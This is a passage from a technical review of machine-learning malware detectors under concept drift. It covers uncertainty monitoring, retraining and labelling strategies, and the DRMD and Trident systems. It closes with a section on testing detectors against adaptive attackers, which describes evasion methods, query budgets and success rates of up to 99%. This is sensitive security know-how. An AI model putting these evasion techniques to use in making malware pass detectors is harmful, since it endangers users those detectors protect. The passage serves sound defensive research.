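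DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin was best at ranking its own errors, with the lowest excess area. With 50, 100 or 200 labels a month, DRMD still had the highest F1, and DeepDrebin, with or without CCE, still had the lowest excess area.

The rankings also got worse over time for 13 of the 16 scores. Herzog and colleagues measured ranking quality as the probability that a wrong verdict gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. For DeepDrebin, it fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six. For HCC's pseudo-loss, it fell from 0.62 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

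### Why mistakes can look certain

Some models made more mistakes where they were most confident. The typical error rate over all apps was 8.1%, but it was 13.0% among the 1% of verdicts with DRMD's highest confidence. Among the most confident 1% by CADE's distance score, it was 16.8%, and it stayed above 8.1% until about 35% of verdicts were accepted.

The likely reason is that most of the mistakes are missed malware. If a tenth of the apps are malicious, a detector with an error rate of 8.1% and an F1 of 38% catches only about a quarter of the malware, and roughly nine in ten of its errors are misses. The detector has placed the missed malware on the goodware side of the boundary, where most apps are harmless and confidence is usually high.

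A Drebin-style model, for example, adds up feature weights. A new malicious app may lack the old warning signs and contain common advertising and network features with negative weights, so its score falls far below the threshold, like an ordinary harmless app's. Features absent from the training data have no weight, so they cannot reduce the model's confidence.

Distance scores fail for a similar reason. CADE relies on mistakes lying far from the centres of known classes, but on Hypercube the mistakes were concentrated at ordinary distances. Malware hidden in a copy of a popular app can look like typical goodware.

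Retraining does not necessarily lower a model's confidence. Herzog and colleagues also tried a threshold that they set in early 2022 and left unchanged. Fewer apps arrived in later months, so this threshold would have withheld about 300 verdicts a month if the distribution of scores had stayed the same. With eleven of the sixteen scores, it withheld only 104 to 242. Most of the models had become more confident while their F1 was falling, so an operator who took a low number of withheld verdicts as a sign that the model was still accurate would have been misled.

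### When withholding verdicts lowers F1

Withholding verdicts lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the sixteen scores. This can happen even if a score identifies errors better than chance, because F1 ignores harmless apps that the detector correctly passes. Suppose a detector catches 100 malicious apps, misses 100 and raises 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.57. If the operator withholds 40 of the correct detections, 10 of the misses and 20 of the false alarms, F1 on the remaining apps falls to 0.50, because the operator withheld 40% of the correct detections but only 20% of the errors.

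The same model can gain or lose depending on which score it uses. HCC lost 13.3 points with class probability and gained 4.1 with the pseudo-loss, even though the pseudo-loss was worse at ranking errors. HCC also withheld more verdicts with the pseudo-loss. CADE's 35.5-point loss with class probability is less reliable because many apps had tied scores and the threshold missed its target by a wide margin.

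All four conformal scores raised F1 by 6 to 7 points, probably because they compare files flagged as malware only with other flagged files, and files passed as benign only with other passed files. Ordinary confidence puts both groups on one scale, where borderline detections may be discarded first. However, the conformal versions also received different labels during the updates, so the difference in F1 can't be attributed to the scores alone.

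A system with a lower F1 on accepted apps may still catch as much malware overall, because an analyst may confirm the detections it withheld. Herzog and colleagues did not measure the result after that review. Withholding can be worthwhile if analysts have time to examine the files promptly.

Operators also need a predictable workload. Even with monthly adjustment, the share of verdicts withheld ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, against a target of 11.7%. For HCC's pseudo-loss, the original fixed threshold withheld verdicts on 1,159 apps a month, or 38% of incoming apps. F1 on the accepted apps rose by 14.6 points, but few teams could review so many apps.

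### Better results on three older datasets

The same study contains evidence that monitoring can work much better. Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older datasets. The table shows the results for DeepDrebin with 400 labels a month. The figures in brackets are the shares of errors that random selection would find.

| | Hypercube | AndroZoo | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
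| Months evaluated | 30 | 17 | 65 | 35 |
| Mean F1 (%) | 38.5 | 69.7 | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| F1 change per month (points) | −1.23 | +1.87 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Errors in top 400 (%) | 30.3 (11.7) | 64.0 (37.0) | 70.6 (11.8) | 60.5 (15.4) |
| F1 change on accepted apps (points) | −7.4 | +11.0 | +3.3 | +4.5 |

On APIGraph, most of DeepDrebin's errors were among the apps an analyst would check, and withholding verdicts helped. Across all five methods and four label budgets, F1 was almost flat on APIGraph. Its monthly changes ranged from −0.55 to +0.14 points on Transcendent and were mostly positive on AndroZoo.

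Part of the difference may come from training. DeepDrebin was retrained from scratch each month on the older datasets, but on Hypercube its existing weights were updated using at most the 5,000 newest labelled apps. Training cannot explain the whole difference, because Drebin was retrained from scratch on Hypercube too and still lost 1.32 points a month. Hypercube also takes its malware and goodware from a single store, which removes the shortcut that can make a dataset such as APIGraph easier.

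Even on the older data, a monitor could fail without a drop in F1. With 50 labels a month on AndroZoo, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month, while the chance that an error looked more uncertain than a correct verdict fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

### The objection that this was already known

Herzog and colleagues printed the reviews of an earlier version of their paper that covered only four detectors. Three of the four reviewers leaned towards accepting it. The fourth objected that earlier work had already established the main findings. A 2019 study had shown that uncertainty estimates get worse when data change, and a 2023 study of image classifiers had found that elaborate confidence methods do not necessarily beat softmax. The reviewer added that MalCertain had already addressed the problem for Android malware.

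Herzog and colleagues replied that they were not proposing a new way to estimate uncertainty. Earlier studies had used fixed test sets, whereas theirs followed models through months of drift, retraining and limited labelling. They also added MalCertain to the comparison, where it had the second-lowest F1 and was below average at ranking errors. The objection is fair about the general principle, but an operator could not have learned from the earlier work how many errors a monthly review would miss. The new figures apply only to Android apps with Drebin features.

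The same reviewer found that the released code used one threshold throughout, although the paper described adjusting it monthly. The revised version uses the adjusted thresholds for all its main results and includes the fixed-threshold results for comparison.

A third reviewer pointed out that the files a model gets wrong are not always the most useful to label. Labelling a correctly classified file can still improve the model, while labelling a hundred near-identical mistakes may add little more than labelling one. Testing this would require a comparison with randomly chosen files, and Herzog and colleagues list that comparison among the points they did not address.

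## Deciding when to retrain and which files to label

A drift alarm helps only if someone acts on it, usually by retraining the model. Retraining needs newly labelled files, and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) names the cost of labels as the main obstacle, because each one takes either an expert's reverse engineering or a slow sandbox analysis. An operator therefore has to decide how often to retrain, how many files to label and which ones.

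### A fixed schedule or an alarm

The simplest policy is to retrain at regular intervals, whether or not anything has changed. The alternative is to retrain when a drift monitor raises an alarm. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) ran both policies on the same Android malware, along with a model that they never retrained. They sorted each of five families by date and divided it into batches of 50 files. In every batch, the model had to tell that family apart from a second family used as a control.

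Their best monitor was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the files in a batch and needs no labels. The monitor then computes the ratio of files outside the boundary to files inside it for the next batch. If the ratio changes by more than a set threshold, it raises an alarm, and the classifier trains on the batch that follows. A second monitor clustered the files and checked whether the clusters became more or less distinct. A third used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. These are the results for a neural network:

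| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.825 | All |
| Retrain at every batch | 0.967 | None |
| Alarm from one-class support vector machine | 0.949 | 65% |
| Alarm from clustering | 0.948 | 58% |
| Alarm from maximum mean discrepancy | 0.938 | 69% |

The families had 92 batches on average, so 65% fewer retrainings means about 32 instead of 91. *Cluster analysis and concept drift detection in malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025) had earlier found that retraining after alarms from clustering came within 0.5% of periodic retraining on average.

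These results provide little evidence about malware detection itself, because the models separated malware families from each other and were given no goodware. The control files also stayed the same throughout, so only half of each test batch could drift. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the models on the test files because the batches were too small to set aside separate files for tuning, and they describe the results as an upper bound.

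The study also didn't compare the alarms with a slower fixed schedule. Retraining at every third batch would avoid about two thirds of the retrainings without needing a monitor. If that schedule also scored 0.949, the alarms would have added nothing. Until someone makes that comparison, it seems safer to retrain on a regular schedule and use alarms only to bring an update forward, because a monitor can miss important changes.

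### What each label buys

Kan and colleagues measured how much labelling new files helped over 48 months, from 2015 to 2018. They used active learning, which means retraining on a small set of new files whose labels should help the model most. Each month they labelled the apps with the most uncertain verdicts, added them to the training data and retrained Drebin. The last column converts the number of labels into working days, using a 2016 estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand.

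| Apps labelled | Labels over 48 months | AUT for F1 | AUT gained per extra thousand labels | Days at 80 files a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.496 | – | 0 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.632 | 0.0682 | 25 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.698 | 0.0082 | 126 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.705 | 0.0007 | 252 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.763 | 0.0019 | 629 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.794 | 0.0002 | 2,519 |

The smallest labelling budget required about half a day's work a month and recovered 46% of the difference between no updates and full labelling. Labelling everything would have taken the average company 2,519 days, even working weekends, but the test period lasted only 1,461. Per label, the first increase in the budget gained more than 300 times as much as the last.

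The figures for the middle steps are rough. Drebin hardly improved when the labeling budget doubled from 5% to 10%, but it did improve when the budget rose from 10% to 25%. DeepDrebin improved more evenly over the same steps, from 0.713 to 0.753 and then 0.793, so Drebin's plateau may be due to chance.

The length of the test also affects how many labels seem to be enough. Over the first 24 months, Drebin scored 0.808 with either 10% or all of the labels. Full labelling scored higher only in the later years, so a two-year test would have made 10% look sufficient.

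Operators can also have analysts check the apps on which a classifier withholds its verdict. Kan and colleagues combined an unchanged Drebin model with the inductive version of Transcendent, which withheld verdicts on 29,391 apps over the 48 months. AUT on the remaining apps was 0.537. Checking the withheld apps would take 367 days, almost 15 times as long as labelling 1,993 apps, and the gain in AUT was less than a third as large. When they raised malware's share of the training data to 55%, Transcendent withheld verdicts on only 10,891 apps, which would take 136 days to check, and AUT rose to 0.558.

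This comparison is somewhat unfair to rejection, because AUT doesn't count the malware that analysts find among the withheld apps. With DeepDrebin and a tuned training mix, rejection had an AUT of 0.804 over two years, compared with 0.791 for active learning with a 25% budget. Over four years, however, rejection scored 0.635 and active learning 0.801. Withholding a verdict keeps a likely mistake out of the results, but the model learns from the withheld app only if the analyst's label goes into the next round of training.

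### Choosing the files

Kan and colleagues tested only one way of choosing files. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared eight on Android and seven of those on Windows, where the eighth would have taken too much time and memory. The Android data had 137,500 test apps from 2020 to mid-2022, in quarterly batches. The Windows data came from EMBER, in monthly batches. Four approaches show the range:

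- Random selection ignores the model's output.
- Uncertainty sampling picks the files whose scores are closest to even odds.
- CoreSet picks the files that are furthest from those already chosen, so that the selection covers the whole feature space.
- BADGE looks for files that are both uncertain and different from each other. It represents each file by how strongly its label would change the model, then picks a spread of these representations.

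The table gives average F1 in percent, with the threshold set to flag 1% of goodware. The Android model is a linear support vector machine and the Windows model is a random forest. The uncertainty sampling results are for the version based on entropy, which measures how evenly the score is split between the two classes.

| | Android, 1% labelled | Android, 10% labelled | Windows, 1% labelled | Windows, 10% labelled |
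|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.5 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| Uncertainty | 80.9 | 85.5 | 68.3 | 90.4 |
| CoreSet | 79.9 | 83.2 | 64.8 | 82.1 |
| BADGE | 82.9 | 86.3 | 78.3 | 90.3 |
| No retraining | 80.0 | 80.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| All files labelled | 85.4 | 85.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |

With 10% of the labels, both uncertainty sampling and BADGE nearly matched or slightly exceeded the results of full labelling. With 1%, the choice of method mattered much more. Uncertainty sampling did more than eight points worse than random selection on Windows, which supports the reviewer's warning that the files the classifier is least certain about are not always the most useful to label. Many of these files may be near-copies of one another, which BADGE avoids choosing.

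A very small update can also make a classifier worse. Models updated with randomly selected files on Android, or with files chosen by CoreSet on either platform, scored below the model that was never retrained. Minnei and colleagues explain that a few unrepresentative files can shift the decision boundary in the wrong direction.

Small differences between methods mean little when only 1% of files are labeled. Minnei and colleagues tested three formulas for uncertainty: the margin between the two class probabilities, the probability of the likelier class, and entropy. With only two classes, all three rank files in the same order. Their results for the linear model were identical, but a random forest trained on the same Android data with 1% of labels scored 76.3, 78.5 and 78.4. The gap of about two points must come from tied scores or randomness in training.

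Whether labelling 10% of files is practical also depends on how many arrive. For the Android data, a tenth is about 1,375 apps a quarter, or 17 days' work at 80 files a day. The Windows data averaged 62,500 files a month, so labelling a tenth of each month's files would take 78 days. Labelling 1% would take about eight days, but with that budget a poor selection method can waste the effort.

### Letting the detector label its own files

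Self-labelling, also called pseudo-labelling, requires no analyst. The model labels the new files it is most confident about and then trains on those labels. For example, it might label files scoring above 0.95 as malware and files scoring below 0.05 as goodware.

A model that labels its own training files can end up learning from its confident mistakes. Suppose a new malware family has 100 files in one month and 70 of them score close to zero. The model labels those 70 as goodware and trains on them. The next version associates the family's features with goodware, so it gives the next month's files even lower scores and mislabels more of them. A stricter confidence cutoff does not remove the problem, because an old model often gives missed malware scores as low as those of ordinary goodware.

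Minnei and colleagues found that self-labelling alone generally did worse than not retraining. On Windows, the unchanged model had an F1 of 66.3%. Self-labelling the most confident 10% of files, with the same cutoff for malware and goodware, lowered F1 to 60.3%, and self-labelling 60% lowered it to 55.7%. Using separate cutoffs for the two classes, which was meant to stop goodware from dominating the new labels, gave even lower scores of 58.5% and 54.6%, respectively.

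Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in DroidEvolver, an Android detector in which five linear models vote on the labels used for updates. Its F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7 with these labels and above 0.8 when the researchers supplied the true ones. The gap appeared in the first month of testing.

Self-labels can still help if analysts label some files first. Minnei and colleagues retrained the model on the analysts' labels, let the updated model label other files, and then retrained it again. This method beat active learning alone when analysts labelled 1% of the Android files or 2% of the Windows files. The best settings used self-labels for only 20% of the Android files and 10% of the Windows files. Minnei and colleagues show only the settings that scored best on the test data, so an operator choosing settings in advance should expect a smaller gain. When analysts labelled more files, self-labelling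 added little.

### How much of the past to keep

An operator can retrain with a newly labelled batch in two ways. A cold start discards the old model and trains a new one on all the available data. A warm start continues training the existing model using the new labels. A warm start takes less computation, but a neural network trained only on new files can lose what it learned from old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The weights that helped it recognise an old family change to fit the new data, and training on that data alone does not correct the change.

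Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) warn in *MADAR* that attackers could bring back old malware that a detector no longer recognises after an update. The usual defence is replay, which mixes a sample of old files into each update. MADAR chooses the malware part of that sample by dividing it among families in proportion to their size, then filling half of each family's share with typical files and half with unusual ones. If the sample has room for 5,000 malicious files, a family that makes up 4% of past malware gets 200 places, 100 for typical files and 100 for unusual ones.

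Rahman and colleagues compared this with random replay on monthly batches of Windows files from 2018 and yearly batches of Android apps from 2008 to 2016. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Old files available for each update | Windows, random | Windows, MADAR | Android, random | Android, MADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| 10,000 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
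| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| 200,000 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 97.0 |

Accuracy without replay was 93.1% on Windows and 94.4% on Android, compared with 96.4% and 97.3% when training on all the data. The Android difference is larger than it looks, because labeling every app benign would already give about 90% accuracy.

Keeping old files helped, but choosing them carefully worked little better than choosing them at random. MADAR never beat random replay by more than 0.6 points in this table, though it did much better than several replay methods designed for images, some of which scored about 70% on Windows. Random replay also needs no family labels, which many malicious files lack. MADAR may be more useful for naming a file's family, where it reached 85.8% on Windows malware with 20,000 files, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier method.

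After each update, Rahman and colleagues tested the model only on held-out files from periods it had already been trained on. The scores therefore measure how well the model retained its earlier training more than how well it resists drift.

Chen and colleagues retrained an Android detector every month from 2015 to 2021 using only the previous three months of data, then tested it on the next month. F1 stayed high throughout, so three months of fully labelled data were enough to classify the next month's apps. They did not test whether the model still recognised malware from years earlier. An operator who expects old malware to return can train on a recent window plus a random sample of older files, and test the model on both. *SEED* (2026), which proposes a way to update Android and Windows detectors on a label budget, also assumes that the operator keeps only part of the old data.

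Antivirus companies face these choices on a much larger scale. Rahman and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, describe four unattractive options: drop old files and risk missing revived malware, leave out new files and miss new trends, retrain less often, or pay to retrain frequently on everything. They cite a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day from AV-TEST, a company that tests antivirus products. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft's report that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025. That figure is self-reported and does not show how often Microsoft retrains its models. Even at AV-TEST's lower figure, a team labelling 80 files a day by hand would examine only one new sample in about 5,600.

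### Old features or new ones

Retraining can also update the list of features. Chen and colleagues based their finding that new features hardly matter partly on a monthly retraining experiment. They compared a version that kept the 20,000 features chosen from the first three months of 2015 with one that reselected 20,000 features each month.

The two versions had almost the same F1 for nearly seven years, and the fixed list was slightly better towards the end. By late 2021, the apps had accumulated 3.6 million distinct features, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in recent apps. Those remaining features were enough, provided the model kept learning new weights for them. Chen and colleagues suggest that frequent refreshing may add features that are useful only briefly. They got the same result on Windows, where a fixed list still gave an F1 of 0.93 after two years.

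Refreshing the features helped DroidEvolver when it trained on its own labels, which were often wrong, but made almost no difference when it trained on true labels. For an operator with reliable labels, a fixed feature list is the simpler choice, and it makes warm starts easier because the model's inputs stay the same.

Minnei and colleagues check whether old features still work by testing whether each one is significantly associated with malware or with goodware, first in the training data and then in the next batch. A feature scores 1 if the two results agree, and −1 if they conflict or only one shows an association. The average score over all features correlated with F1 at 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows. The check needs labels for the new batch, so it can explain a decline but not predict one.

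### DRMD: learning when to ask an analyst

The methods described so far use one component to classify files and a separate rule to decide which ones an analyst should see. DRMD, by McFadden and colleagues, trains a single model to do both. The model classifies each app as goodware or malware, or withholds a verdict. An analyst labels the apps left without a verdict, and those labels become training data for the next update.

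The rewards for these actions determine what the model learns. For a verdict, the reward is:

R = T × I × A

A is 1 if the verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. I is 1 for goodware and 10 for malware, because malware makes up about a tenth of the apps. T is half the number of months since the first training app, with a minimum of 0.5, so recent apps count more. Catching a malicious app from month 6 scores 3 × 10 × 1 = 30 points, and missing it scores −30.

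When the model withholds a verdict, it gains a tenth of the penalty it avoided if the verdict would have been wrong, and loses ten times the reward it gave up if the verdict would have been right. Withholding also carries a small fixed penalty, for instance 0.1. For the same malicious app, the model gains 2.9 points by withholding if it would have missed the app and loses 300.1 if it would have caught it. The model should therefore withhold a verdict only when it is very likely to be wrong. When McFadden and colleagues offered the withholding action without these rewards, the model never used it.

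The researchers tested DRMD on Transcendent and an earlier build of Hypercube, using Drebin's features and Ramda, a compact set of 379 features. The table shows results with a fixed cost of 0.1. In the first version, DRMD sets the number of apps sent for labelling. In the second, the researchers add uncertain apps or remove some that DRMD selected, so that it always trains on 400 new labels a month. The last column compares this second version with the best rival, which had the same budgets for labels and for withheld verdicts.

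| Dataset and features | Labels a month, DRMD's choice | AUT, DRMD's choice | AUT, 400 labels a month | Difference from best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, Drebin | 8 | 0.63 | 0.79 | +0.12 |
| Hypercube, Ramda | 947 | 0.67 | 0.59 | +0.39 |
| Transcendent, Drebin | 7 | 0.59 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Transcendent, Ramda | 460 | 0.66 | 0.67 | +0.07 |

With the same rewards, DRMD selected 7 files a month for labeling in one setting and 947 in another, so an operator could not plan how many analysts to assign. With Drebin's features it selected too few, and a fixed labeling budget greatly improved its results. The fixed budget gives up part of the original idea, because people again decide how many files to label.

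Across 48 combinations of dataset, features, budget and cost, the fixed-budget version beat the best rival 41 times, by an average of 12.33 ± 12.43 points of AUT on a scale of 100. Much of that average comes from Hypercube with Ramda features, where the rivals were very weak. In the table's second row, the best rival had an AUT of 0.20, just above the 0.18 that flagging every app would score. On Transcendent with Drebin's features, the most established of the four pairings of dataset and features, DRMD lost to a simpler detector at the larger label budgets.

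McFadden and colleagues also report gains from updating DRMD on a sliding window of recent labels instead of the full history. AUT rose in all four settings, by up to 15 points. But the model also selected more samples for labeling in every setting, so the window may not account for the whole gain. Each setting had only one run, and the ± figure describes variation between settings, not between repeated runs.

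### Trident: behaviour instead of new labels

Saul and colleagues built Trident to make frequent retraining unnecessary. It relies on the idea that malware authors can change a file's appearance more easily than what the program has to do. A large language model reads sandbox reports of what each program did and writes detection rules based on the suspicious behaviour.

The language model's direct verdicts were not accurate enough. In a trial with 500 malicious and 500 benign Windows programs, it detected 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. One benign program had changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The model labelled this suspicious, although a rule for the same behaviour matched 2.3% of benign programs.

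One advantage of rules is that researchers can test them before use. The language model wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs. Saul and colleagues discarded rules that matched any of 7,006 benign programs, failed to match the program they came from or did not run properly, which left 8,648. They then grouped rules that described the same behaviour. A program counts as benign if it matches no rules, uncertain if it matches one to six groups, and malware if it matches more than six.

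Trident takes a majority vote among these rules, the language model's own reading of the report and a boosted-tree model that uses EMBER's static features. It uses the language model's reading only if the rules and the tree model do not agree. If the rules are uncertain and the other two disagree, the tree model's score decides the verdict. Only 1.2% of verdicts need this tie-break.

Saul and colleagues built the system with data from September 2019 and tested it on the next 12 months of BODMAS, a collection of timestamped Windows programs. They compared it with two versions of the tree model alone, one left unchanged and another retrained monthly with a random 1% of the previous month's files.

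| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Tree model, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Rules, with the language model for uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The unchanged tree model's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's began and ended at 0.975. Much of the difference came from new families. In 11 of the 12 months, the rules missed a smaller share of them than the tree model did, because new malware often repeated behaviour from older families. The rules missed malware mainly when the sandbox report contained little information because the program had either crashed or detected the sandbox and hidden its behaviour. The static model could still catch some of these programs, so combining the two worked better than using either alone.

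Trident matched monthly retraining without using new labels, but this saved little labeling work. The test had about 6,600 programs a month, so labeling 1% of them means fewer than 70 labels, which is less than a day's work at 80 a day. Trident instead needs a sandbox report for every program, and each report can take five minutes or more. At five minutes each, one month's programs would need about 550 hours of sandbox time, plus the fees for the language model. Saul and colleagues suggest that a working system would use other methods for the easy cases.

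The test also left out 47% of the benign programs in BODMAS and 13% of the malware, because they had no usable sandbox report. A deployed system would have to classify such programs some other way.

The language model may have read about the BODMAS malware during training, which ended years after the dataset appeared. To check whether this mattered, Saul and colleagues collected 4,896 malicious programs first seen in 2026, after the model's training data ended. They used 4,307 to create new rules and tested them on the rest. Recall was 93.9%, compared with 94.2% for the rules on BODMAS, so memorisation probably does not explain the rules' success. The programs for creating and testing the rules came from the same period, so the experiment did not test drift. It also included no new benign programs, so the false-positive rate on current software remains unknown.

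## Testing a detector against attackers who adapt to it

Retraining fits a detector to files that analysts have already labelled. It does not show what happens when a malware author studies the detector and alters a file until it passes. To measure that risk, a tester takes malware that the detector catches, alters it within set limits and counts how much then gets through. The attack success rate is the share of previously detected malware that the detector misses after these changes. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limits, because a rate of 80% could mean that the detector is fragile or that the attacker had unrealistic advantages.

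### What the test has to specify

Attackers differ in how much they know about a detector. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can calculate which change would lower a file's score most. An attacker who sees only scores can tell whether a change helped, even if the verdict stays the same. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets no sign of progress until a file passes. An attacker with no access has to train a substitute detector, alter files until they pass it, and hope the altered files also pass the real one.

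The term "black-box" covers more than one of these cases. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an attacker who sees the detector's score, while *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one who sees only verdicts and so has a harder task. Success rates for two black-box attacks may therefore not be comparable.

The tester also sets a query budget, which is how many versions of each file the attacker may submit to the detector. Scano and colleagues allowed 40 queries, and McFadden and colleagues allowed 20. A small budget is more realistic if the detector's owner could notice someone submitting many versions of one program.

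The result of a test also depends on which changes the attacker may make. McFadden and colleagues warn that an attack can seem to choose its changes well merely because it has better ones to choose from. They gave competing Android attacks the same set of changes wherever the attack method could use them, and added an attacker who picked changes at random. Random picks succeeded 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% to 65.2% for three earlier attacks and 78.8% for their own attack. Most of the success came from the available changes, which would not have been clear without the random baseline.

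Attack success also does not measure whether the altered malware still works or how long it took to make. *PhantomCall* (2026) therefore adds measures of the share of successful evasions that behave like the original and the rate at which the attack produces them.

Detectors should be compared on the same malware, because each one catches different files. A weak detector may catch only the most obvious files, which are also the hardest to disguise, and so appear robust. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* solves this by running its attacks only on malware that every model in the comparison detects. This makes the sample smaller and easier to detect. In that study, it had between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the false-positive rate.

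### The evasion problem in symbols

Let z be a malicious program, φ(z) its feature vector and f the detector's score, with files at or above the threshold τ flagged as malware. T is the set of allowed changes, h(z, t) is the program after change t, and B(z) is what the program does when it runs. For a program that the detector catches, so that f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, the attacker's task is:

find t in T, with size(t) ≤ λ, such that f(φ(h(z, t))) < τ and B(h(z, t)) = B(z)

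λ limits the amount of change, for instance the number of separate edits. Scano and colleagues define the task as minimising the score under such a limit, and check afterwards that the malware's behaviour is unchanged. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) makes unchanged behaviour part of the formula.

*Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector could correctly flag every working variant of a malicious program, in which case no attack can succeed. Even when some variant would evade the detector, a search with a limited budget may miss it. The Drebin version of McFadden and colleagues' test had 3,143 possible changes, which gives more than 10^51 ways to choose 20 of them. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the detector would catch every variant. If the altered files really work, the measured success rate is a lower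 bound, because a better search with the same changes and budget could succeed more often.

### Why changing the numbers is not enough

The formula starts from a real program, so it describes an attack in problem space. Many researchers instead alter the feature vector directly, which is an attack in feature space. This is much faster because they don't have to rebuild or run a program. But feature extraction works in only one direction, and many vectors correspond to no program, as Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tarallo*.

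The EMBER features include the file's size and a count of each byte value. The counts have to add up to the size, so a vector in which only one count has changed describes an impossible file. Other altered vectors describe a program that could exist but would no longer do what the attacker wants. For example, setting Drebin's feature for sending text messages to 0 may lower the score of a FakeInstaller sample, but this malware makes money by sending those messages.

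Changes to a real program also have side effects. Suppose that hiding one feature would lower a linear detector's score by 0.9, but the only way to hide it adds another feature with a weight of 0.9. The score would drop by 0.9 in a feature-space attack but stay the same for the real program.

Attack success can differ greatly depending on whether the attacker changes the detector's input directly or alters the program itself. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested a Windows detector that turns each program into an image and adapts to new data every month. When the researchers changed pixel values slightly, with full knowledge of the model, every attack succeeded. When they altered the programs themselves and saw only the detector's scores, 13% of attacks succeeded. Part of the difference comes from the second attacker's weaker knowledge. The researchers attribute the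 low rate to the detector's design, because changes to a working program affected only small parts of the image and the model largely ignored them. Training the detector against one attack gave no reliable protection from the other.

Feature-space results can be close to those from real apps. Scano and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of two linear Android detectors. The attacker had to change an average of one feature to evade Drebin and 6.2 to evade SecSVM. The rebuilt apps needed no more changes than a simulated attack on the feature values because the edits had almost no side effects, which the researchers could learn only by rebuilding the apps.

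### Confirming that the altered program still works

Most researchers have checked altered Android apps by installing them and perhaps opening them. This can miss a lot, because malicious code often runs in the background. Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its altered copy on a real phone with the same simulated taps. A copy passed if it did not crash and made every security-sensitive system call recorded from the original.

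Scano and colleagues applied this test to AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack. Only 66 of 100 altered apps could be rebuilt and installed, and 28 of the 50 that they tested further kept their behaviour. Correcting for broken apps lowered the attack's success rate against Drebin, with 40 queries, from 84% to about 48%. For their own attack, 46 of 50 apps passed, and the rate fell from 94% to 86%. The corrected rates are estimates because they multiplied each success rate by the average share of working apps, which assumes that evading apps break as often as the others.

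The check also makes mistakes. Two of the four failures in the researchers' own sample came from apps that broke when they were unpacked and rebuilt without any other change. In the other two, the recording tool could not trace all the calls. A tester should therefore run rebuilt but otherwise unaltered files through the same check. Each pair of apps also ran for only four minutes, so the check would miss behaviour that starts later or waits for a command from the attacker's server.

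Testing is also harder when malware behaves differently each time it runs. Digregorio and colleagues found that a change designed around one recorded run could fail in the next because the program made different calls. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the altered program ran again and the detector classified the new recording as benign.

### What recent attacks achieved

These evaluations differ in too many ways for a ranking, but they show what attackers achieved under stated limits.

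| Evaluation | Target | What the attacker saw | Queries per file | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden and colleagues | Seven Android detectors, static features | Verdicts | 20 | 78.8% |
| Scano and colleagues | Three Android detectors, static features | Scores | 40 | 85–96%, or 78–88% after correction for broken apps |
| *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* | One Windows detector, program images | Scores | Up to 240 | 13% |
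| Digregorio and colleagues | Two Windows detectors, recorded calls | The full model, or only a substitute | None in the substitute case | Up to 99% |

McFadden and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 in the Hypercube dataset. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a substitute detector, which had been trained on different apps. The attacker then attempted to evade the real detector, deciding after each change to an app whether to query that detector. They tested 1,764 combinations of substitute and real detectors.

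The defender gained little safety from the attacker not knowing the model. When the substitute model used the same learning method and features as the target, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, with an average of 3.6 queries. When the method, features and training year all differed, success fell to 73.0% and the average rose to 8.5 queries. DRMD was the hardest target, and the attack succeeded against it 41.1% of the time in this last case.

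However, McFadden and colleagues calculated how each change would alter the features without rebuilding or running the apps. Their changes insert pieces of code that earlier researchers had taken from harmless apps. Scano and colleagues examined an earlier attack of this type and found that the finished apps differed in 20.7 of Drebin's features per app, compared with the 5.0 calculated in advance. After repairs to its software, the attack still evaded the detector, though many of the apps no longer behaved like the originals. The 78.8% is therefore good evidence about the search strategy but weaker evidence about working malware.

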